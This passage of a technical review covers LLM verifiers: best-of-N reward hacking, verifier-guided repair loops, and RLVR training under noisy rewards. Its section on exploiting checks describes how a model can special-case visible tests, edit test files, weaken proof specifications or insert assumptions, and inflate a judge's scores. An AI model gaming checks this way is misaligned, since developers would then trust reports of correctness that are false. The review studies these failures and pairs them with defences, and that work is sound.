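In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the verifier's score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 samples, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger reward model, adding errors to a quarter of the labels in some runs. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning either N or λ recovered the peak. When the verifier's score was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the verifier.

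Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also allow negative weights, so a verifier that is reliably wrong becomes useful. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial verifier whose accuracy they could set. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve, the best weight was negative, and the system did better than if it had ignored the verifier. They set the weights using 200 questions with known answers.

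These methods all need some true labels, and without them λ is a guess. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, moderate values of λ did modestly better than best-of-75, but no single value was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) instead proposes stopping the sampling early. This reduced the drop in accuracy on datasets where accuracy eventually fell and saved compute, but it did not improve accuracy where accuracy kept rising.

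### Is best-of-N the wrong method?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is a poor method or just needs a better choice of N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) argues that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best N. The analysis assumes that the verifier's squared error is small on average over the base model's answers, and it measures success by the expected true quality of the chosen answer. The paper proposes an alternative that penalises choices that move the results too far from the base model, so performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

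Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this conclusion depends on how success and verifier error are measured. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random one from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the verifier's error, ε, by how often it puts two random answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method using only samples and scores can guarantee much better results.

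Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because good answers become easier to find. The other is N·ε·log(1/ε), which grows with N because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely. If 0.1% of a model's answers are bad ones that the verifier rates above everything else, best-of-N picks one of them about 1% of the time with 10 samples and about 10% with 100.

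Win rate and expected quality differ most when a few mistakes do great harm. Suppose that one time in a hundred, best-of-N chooses a program that wipes a user's database. This lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, however valuable the data was, but expected quality falls further the more valuable the data was. Sriraman and Block's result is therefore most relevant when it matters how often an answer is better, as in comparisons of writing, and less reassuring when it matters how bad the worst answers are. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find that best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen.

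Sriraman and Block accept that too large an N still causes reward hacking, and they propose a simple fix. The developer chooses a number M, draws N samples, and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. With M = 50 and N = 1,000, that is one of the top 20. The bound on the shortfall now contains M·ε instead of N·ε, so extra samples can't make the bound worse. By the verifier's scores, the chosen answer beats a random one about 99% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000, so little is lost if the verifier is right. The developer still has to choose M, though, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method.

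### Penalising unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of answers that look unlike the ones the verifier can judge reliably, whereas hedging treats all high scores as equally suspect. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. Its prediction error is larger on answers unlike these, so the error indicates how unusual an answer is. The adjusted score is the reward model's score minus λ times this error. Training the network requires only prompts and sampled answers, not labels.

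Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, and trained the network only on GSM8K problems. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Method | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
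| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. But choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well on GSM8K as combining the score with the penalty, and better on the other two benchmarks. On those two, using the score made the selection worse even with the penalty, so much of the improvement came from relying less on a poor verifier. The results don't show how much the penalty would help with a good verifier. The penalty could also count against the right answer on a hard problem, where most samples are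 wrong and a correct solution may look unusual.

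## Verifier messages as feedback for repair

A repair loop sends a failed answer and the verifier's message back to the model for revision, and repeats this until an answer passes or the budget runs out. GPT-4.1 did something similar when it called AutoPyVerifier's checks on its drafts.

Coding tools differ in how many rounds of repair they allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes one that stops within three rounds and another that allows ten. Most of the gain comes in the early rounds. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models four rounds of repair on short Python exercises, and the first two rounds produced 76 to 95% of the improvement.

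The loop also has to stop once the answer is right. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, made a model keep revising programs whether or not they already worked. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. They recommend saving each version that passes.

### What each kind of message tells the model

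This function should return the largest number in a non-empty list:

```
def largest(a):
    best = a[1]
    for x in a[2:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Python numbers list positions from 0, so `a[1]` is the second element and the function ignores the first. Four verifiers could each report this bug differently.

| Feedback | Message | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
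| Bare verdict | Failed | The function is wrong on some input |
| Failing test | `largest([9, 4, 6])` returned 6, expected 9 | One input and its right output, but not the faulty line |
| Located error | Line 2: list index out of range | Where the program crashed, here on the list `[7]` |
| Failed proof obligation | Cannot prove that no element is larger than the result | A required property that may not hold, but no input that breaks it |

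Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, measure such feedback in bits. A bare verdict carries at most one bit, and usually far less. If 1,000 edits are equally likely to be the right one, identifying it takes about 10 bits, but trying a single edit yields only 0.011 bits on average. A returned value contains at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who knows the expected output can work out the verdict from it. A trace, which records the variables' values at each step, contains at least as much again:

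I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

Here L is the faulty line, b is the verdict, y is the returned value, τ is the trace, and I is the number of bits each message gives about L. In the example, the trace shows `best` starting at 4 and the loop reading only the 6, so the program never read the 9. The inequality limits what a model could learn from each message, but a model may fail to use a long trace.

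Repair rates fit this account. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, for which Python's error message gives the name and line number, but only about 45% of failures where the program ran and gave a wrong output. Wrong outputs may also come from harder problems, so the error message may not explain the whole difference.

A failing test can also lead to a partial repair. Changing `a[1]` to `a[0]` fixes both `[9, 4, 6]` and `[7]`, but the loop now skips the second element, so `[3, 8, 5]` returns 5. A proof verifier would still reject the function, because the proof must cover every possible list. However, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeruSteer*, an unproved obligation doesn't necessarily mean that the program has a bug. Even the fully corrected function would probably fail to verify without a loop invariant, a statement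 that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "`best` is at least as large as every element read so far".

### Repair or start again

A repair loop that makes five attempts should be compared with five fresh samples, not one. If a fresh sample works 30% of the time, five independent samples include at least one working program about 83% of the time. A loop that succeeds 80% of the time would look impressive next to a single sample but do worse than five. The comparison should also count tokens, since a repair prompt includes the failed program and the verifier's message.

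Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with models that are now obsolete. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once. It solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with the same number of fresh samples. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. So writing several different first drafts helped more than repairing the same draft many times. The quality of the explanations limited how well repair worked. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the bugs, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

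*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, July 2026) added a placebo. Small Qwen2.5-Coder models had up to eight retries on 378 Python exercises, with one of four prompts. The table gives the share of exercises solved.

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
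| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did worse when the prompt included the failed program, and the test output gave no measurable improvement over a bare notice of failure. Verma attributes the decline to anchoring. With the failed program in the prompt, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% without it. A comparison with a single attempt would have made the same test output appear to add 12.2 percentage points for the smallest model.

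Larger models do better at repair. In Arimbur's comparison, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval with repair and 90.9% with five fresh samples, and repair used about half the tokens. Another model also did better with repair, and a third did equally well with both methods, but Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples. The 70B model solved only four more problems with repair, and the repair runs always took the most likely token while the fresh samples were random, so the feedback may not account for all of the difference.

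Whether repair helps also depends on the kind of mistake. Adnan and Kuhn took tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve in five rounds and gave Qwen2.5 models either a new loop with traces or six fresh samples. On BigCodeBench, which mostly tests practical programming, the loop with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 tasks and fresh samples solved 227. These counts come from the paper's results table; its abstract gives a lower rate for traces. On contest problems, the loop with traces solved 22 of 449 and fresh samples solved 29, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that contest programs more often fail because the whole approach is wrong, in which case the trace accurately shows what the program did but the program needs a different algorithm. They recommend fresh samples for such problems, and whenever the failing test is hidden.

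If a longer message makes each call ρ times as long, it must reduce the number of calls by at least 1 − 1/ρ to keep their total length from rising. On BigCodeBench, adding one trace made calls about 15% longer, so it had to reduce their number by 13%, and it reduced it by 16%. Adding a trace for every failing test never reduced the number of calls enough to offset their extra length.

In the 2026 studies, therefore, Olausson's answer still holds for small models, but repair now looks better for stronger models that make small mistakes and are shown the failing input. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the balance may have shifted further towards repair.

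### Which failure to repair first

A proof verifier often reports several failures at once, and the order in which they are fixed can determine whether the repair loop succeeds. Jiang and colleagues studied this in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One of their programs adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. Verus could not prove that the sum never exceeds the largest number the computer can store, or that the loop preserves its invariant, which gives a formula for the running sum.

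The existing repair system always treats the possible overflow first, and in this case it then used its remaining four rounds on an assertion it never proved. Starting with the invariant led to a verified program in five rounds, because once the verifier has the formula for the sum, a bound on that formula also rules out the overflow. Later in the successful run, Verus reported the same two types of error at three points, and the right one to repair first was different at the third.

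Jiang and colleagues recorded trees of alternative repairs and trained a small network, VeruSteer, to make such choices by favoring the branches that succeeded. They tested it by replaying its choices on 1,270 recorded trees, without running new repairs. The number of verified programs rose from 185 with the usual order to 194, with 12 gained and three lost. Perfect choices would have reached only 200, because the usual order failed on 1,085 trees and only 15 of those contained a branch that succeeded.

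### Learning from failed attempts

Training a model inside a repair loop doesn't necessarily teach it to repair. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof verifier. In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had one attempt per task. A verified program earned full reward, and one that compiled but failed verification earned partial reward. Average reward on separate validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training, when reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan interprets this gap as overfitting.

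A second experiment used a 30-billion-parameter model and harder tasks, and allowed up to four attempts, with the verifier's messages shown after each failure. A verified program earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth. The share of validation tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, but almost none of this came from repair. Of 320 validation runs that Tan logged, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only three after a failure. In the training logs, more than half of the runs that failed at first then submitted empty or nearly empty edits. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning on writing code improved writing but not repair, which often got worse.

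A model trained this way learns little from failures. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same task. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. In *Failed Rollouts Still Teach*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 78 to 98% of GRPO's updates on a set of repair tasks had identical rewards throughout the group.

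To fix this, they keep a bank of verified programs for each training function, many written by the model itself. When an attempt fails, the software removes comments and differences in variable names, finds the program in the bank that needs the fewest token changes, and trains the model to write it. For the `largest` function, the target would be a version that changes the two wrong positions, not one that sorts the list. After 400 verifier calls during training, Qwen3-14B repaired 75.5% of held-out bugs with this method, compared with 38.7% with GRPO.

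The held-out bugs were new, but the bank contained correct versions of the functions they were in, so the model could succeed partly by reproducing those versions. Programs that differed from everything in the bank fixed 53.5% of the bugs, still more than GRPO's total. The 400 verifier calls also exclude those used to build the bank. In a test on Tower of Hanoi programs that included those calls in the count, the method reached 93.6% in 230 calls, while GRPO reached 68.3% in 1,600.

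A proof verifier's output lists the obligations a program has not met, which gives a model another way to learn from failure. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the share of obligations that a program meets in each category, with some categories weighted more than others. Suppose a task has two obligations about the result, in a category with weight 1, and one about valid list positions, in a category with weight 0.5. The original `largest` function breaks one of each, so it scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or 0.33. The half-repaired version scores 0.67, although both would get 0 from a pass-or-fail reward. On Dafny tasks that required both code and proof, models trained this way verified 93.5% of held-out programs, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward.

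### What wrong feedback costs

A false negative does more damage in a repair loop than in a filter, because the model may break a good answer while trying to fix it. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on optimisation problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost. A language model turns each problem into written mathematics and a program that solves it. The ORSMT system uses exact logical checks to determine whether the mathematics and the program describe the same problem, and it certified 7,867 pairs as matching and 1,905 as different.

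Opt-Verifier, which relies on a language model's judgment, flagged 87% of the mismatched pairs, but also 4,576 of the 7,867 matching ones. Not all of those flags were false alarms, because the mathematics and the program can match but leave out the same requirement, and 3,279 of the matching pairs didn't have the right answer. Even if Opt-Verifier flagged all of these, 1,297 of its flags would still have fallen on matching pairs with the right answer.

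After one round of repair guided by Opt-Verifier, the share of outputs whose mathematics and program matched fell from 43.2% to 25.3%. The number of right answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, even though 511 of the original right answers became wrong. ReLoop, a verifier that tests how a program behaves, flagged only 29 matching pairs and lost no right answers, but it caught under a tenth of the mismatches and ended with 5,760 right answers. ORSMT's own repairs reached 7,309 right answers without losing any, partly because its selection rule keeps an original answer where one exists.

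A false positive ends the repair loop before the output is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote tests for software issues that had none. Of the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's withheld evaluation.

### Exploiting a check without training

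A repair loop can produce an output that passes the check without being correct, even though the model's weights never change. The simplest exploit is to special-case the visible tests, for example by adding `if a == [9, 4, 6]: return 9` to the `largest` function. An agent with access to the test files can also change them.

With a proof verifier, the equivalent is to weaken the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Ma and colleagues list several ways to do this. The model can delete the requirement that no element is larger than the result. It can restrict the permitted inputs, for example to lists whose second element is at least as large as the first, on which the faulty `largest` function is correct. It can also insert a statement that makes the verifier assume the conclusion. In each case the verifier accepts the program, and the proof is valid for the altered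 specification.

Sometimes the specification is weak from the start. The specification for one of Tan's tasks, a packing problem, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed.

When the verifier is a judge, a model can learn over several rounds to raise its score without a matching gain in quality. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Human graders used the same criteria but saw one essay at a time. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the criterion for grammar and punctuation.

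A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the conversation seems to have inflated the scores, not just the use of a language model as judge. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. The experiment used old models and only 23 starting essays, but similar behaviour has appeared since. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's scores came to add a fixed preamble, full of terms the judge favoured, to every explanation.

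### Keeping part of the check out of the loop

Hidden tests counter special-casing, because a program can't contain answers to tests the model has never seen. They matter even when the visible tests are good. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes patches that passed the benchmark's tests for the issue, which the model could see during repair, but broke other behaviour that withheld tests covered. Hidden tests protect less if the loop reports their results after every round, because it can then keep trying until a patch passes.

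Ma and colleagues guard against weakened specifications by comparing the specification in each submitted program with the original and searching for assumptions that replace a proof. This audit overrides the verifier's result. A fully verified program with an unchanged specification scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. Even an unchanged specification can be bad, so Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks for faithfulness and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334.

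*ExecCritic* (2026) applies the same idea to tests. One agent writes the tests without seeing the attempted repair, and a second agent revises the code but can't change the tests. With both agents trained for their roles, the system resolved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original model without tests. The two agents can still misread the issue in the same way, and then incorrect code will pass the tests.

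A final check should therefore come from a source not used in the repair, such as withheld tests or a person. It should also cover the exact version the developer will use, because a pass from an earlier round isn't evidence about code the model has edited since.

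## Verifiers as rewards, and what random errors do to training

Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights thousands of times, each time based on a few of the verifier's verdicts. Random errors in those verdicts can largely cancel out over a long run, depending on how the update works.

### One step of GRPO

Most RLVR studies use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It turns the rewards r for a group of answers to one task, often eight, into an advantage for each answer:

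A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the base-conversion task and the tests accept four. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each accepted program has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one has −1. If the tests accept only one, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

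As in the repair experiments, the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, because every advantage is 0. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, eight independent answers all fail in 66% of groups, but if it solves the task half the time, fewer than 1% of groups have equal rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning from a perfect verifier is fastest on tasks that the policy solves about half the time.

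*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) sets out the full objective, which adds two limits. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. The KL penalty subtracts β times the policy's divergence from a reference model, usually the model before training.

### Combining a check with other rewards

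Developers often want a correct answer to also be clear or well formatted, so they make the check one component of the reward. Suppose the verifier returns a correctness score c of either 0 or 1, and a second scorer returns a clarity score s from 0 to 1.

In a gate, the reward is c × s. A wrong answer gets 0 however clear it is, so the policy can't trade correctness for clarity. But when all the answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only in clarity, and the policy may drop anything that lowers the clarity score, such as a careful check of the result. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) uses the verifier as a different kind of gate. According to Gupta and Joshi, it uses a process reward model only when every answer in the group fails. When Agrawal instead trained directly on the combined step scores, those scores rose while the verifier's scores stayed flat.

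A weighted sum lets a policy make up for wrong answers with clear writing. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) gives half the reward to an execution score and half to a term that estimates how much the written reasoning helps. With equal weights on correctness and clarity, a wrong answer with a clarity of 0.9 gets 0.45, nearly as much as the 0.5 for a right answer with a clarity of 0. On a task that the policy rarely solves, it can raise its reward more easily by writing clearly than by answering correctly.

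Lowering the weight on clarity doesn't always weaken its effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight answers are wrong, but four are clear and four unclear, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether clarity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. Four right and four wrong answers would get the same advantages if they were all equally clear.

A penalty can also encourage behavior that doesn't solve the task. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) subtract 0.25 when a response contains no code block and give 0 to a program that crashes. A policy that can't solve the task therefore scores higher by submitting any program than by submitting none. That is harmless here, but a penalty on length would encourage a policy to give up early on hard problems.

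### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever both kinds of answer have in common, so the policy can learn only from the difference:

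J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR.

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. The invented verifier for the base-conversion task, which accepted 25% of wrong programs and rejected 5% of right ones, also has a J of 0.7. Unlike precision, J doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that noise multiplies the expected update by

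J × (standard deviation of the true rewards) / (standard deviation of the noisy rewards).

For error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, this is 0.70 when half the answers are right, 0.56 when 10% are right and 0.23 when 1% are right. The same verifier therefore loses much more of the signal on hard tasks, where its errors cause most of the variation in rewards.

When J is 0, as when a verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, its verdict carries no information about whether an answer is right. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, so training makes the policy worse.

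Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for w, the share of the policy's answers to a task that are wrong. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether w falls or rises. Any positive J eventually takes w to 0, and noise only makes this slower, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". If the policy never solves the task, w is 1 and nothing changes. The equation assumes very small updates and no KL penalty.

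They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping verdicts, independently for each program. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
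| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended after two passes through the data, so the results don't show whether they would eventually catch up.

Rad and colleagues also conclude from the two runs at J = 0.3 that false positives are the more dangerous error, but by their equation this depends on the policy's accuracy, because the two kinds of error change σ differently. At an accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives, so learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. At an accuracy of 90%, σ is 0.17 with only false positives and 0.44 with only false negatives, so learning is faster with the false positives. Random false positives should therefore slow learning more on tasks the policy usually fails, and random false negatives should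 slow it more on tasks the policy usually solves.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner and colleagues report the most optimistic results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with corrupted test results and evaluated it on 90 other problems with correct results. Training with correct results raised the average reward, roughly the share of tests passed, from 0.49 to 0.89. Flipping up to 20% of the training results lowered the final reward by less than one percentage point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two, but flipping 40% lowered it substantially. Each setting had only a few runs, so the uncertainty is larger than the differences at 30% noise and below. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than training with correct results.

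The effect of noise depends on its kind as well as its amount. In these runs, the software flipped either all the results for a group of answers or none of them. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. A group with equal rewards still has equal rewards after the flip, so it contributes nothing to the update either way.

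Independent flips also give a J of 0.8 at a 10% error rate, but they harm training more. If all eight answers are right, the verifier rejects at least one of them 57% of the time, and the update then makes the rejected answers less likely even though they are right. If one answer in eight is right on average, the signal shrinks to about 0.66 of its size without errors, compared with 0.8 for group flips. In Plesner's experiments, flipping 10% of answers independently lowered Qwen3 8B's best reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. The result for independent flips comes from just two runs.

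Real errors often affect whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. But a checker that can't parse the correct answer rejects the whole group rather than reversing its rewards, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, flipped verdicts independently, and varied the group size from 8 to 32. They report that larger groups didn't close the gap caused by noise and that false negatives did more harm than false positives. For the larger model, they fitted this formula, where x is the false positive rate, p the false negative rate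 and r the group size:

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 log₂ r.

This formula puts accuracy only about one percentage point below the level reached with a perfect verifier when both error rates are 0.3, but 18 points below it when both are 0.4. Going from 8 to 32 answers adds seven points. The formula doesn't support the claim about false negatives, because swapping x and p barely changes the result. It also predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about eight points, which suggests a poor fit more than a benefit from noise. Each setting had only one run.

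The formula can't show whether more computation closes the gap either, because it adds the same amount for larger groups at every noise level. In a separate comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 30% error rates and 64 answers per task than with a perfect verifier and four answers per task. Extra computation can therefore make up for noise, although a developer with a perfect verifier could also use more computation.

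Larger groups make each update less random but don't add updates, whereas "rate, not fate" concerns longer training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues made one pass through the data because the training reward had levelled off by then, but they found that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy.

A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy permanent. Noise weakens the reward's push towards right answers, but the penalty pulls the policy back as strongly as before. In El Mansouri's idealised version of GRPO, a policy starts at 20% accuracy with a penalty weight of β = 1. It settles at 68% with a perfect verifier and at 50% with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.01, the value Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, it gets close to 100% in both cases, so the penalty probably explains little of their gap.

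The effect of random errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and learning should only have slowed, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed.

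Some natural errors behave like random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models against weak test suites and found no growth in the share of reward that went to wrong programs. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger differ from random ones because they depend on what the answer contains.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward:

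corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J.

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an acceptance counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. A right answer earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of method a backward correction.

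The formula has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. The table shows their results with Dr. GRPO and error rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Model | Benchmark | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier | Noisy, corrected |
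|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

The correction helped in every case, but perhaps not only because it undoes the noise. With a single pair of error rates for all tasks, it multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1/J, here 1.43. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty without changing which answers the update favours. That would help explain how the corrected Llama-3.2-1B could beat the same model trained with a perfect verifier. A developer might get a similar gain by lowering the KL coefficient β.

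With real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues first had to estimate the error rates. They took a fifth of the training data, altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. The correction then raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points with Dr. GRPO. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers, so this method may underestimate the false positive rate.

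Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. Suppose that rate is 0.2, and each acceptance counts as +0.2 and each rejection as −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −0.7 if the false positive rate is 0.1 and −0.5 if it is 0.3, so the update points in the right direction in both cases. During training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which gives an estimate of the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward with real verifiers.

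Another approach is to ignore the verifier's less reliable verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on rejected answers when the verifier seldom rejects a right answer but often accepts a wrong one. What a model can learn this way depends on how many wrong answers the verifier catches. Public tests for code caught 82 to 91% of them, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13%.

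The forward and backward corrections assume that errors are random given whether the answer is right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used the model's own wrong answers as references, so the checker rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on this noise even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

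### Why random rewards improved some models

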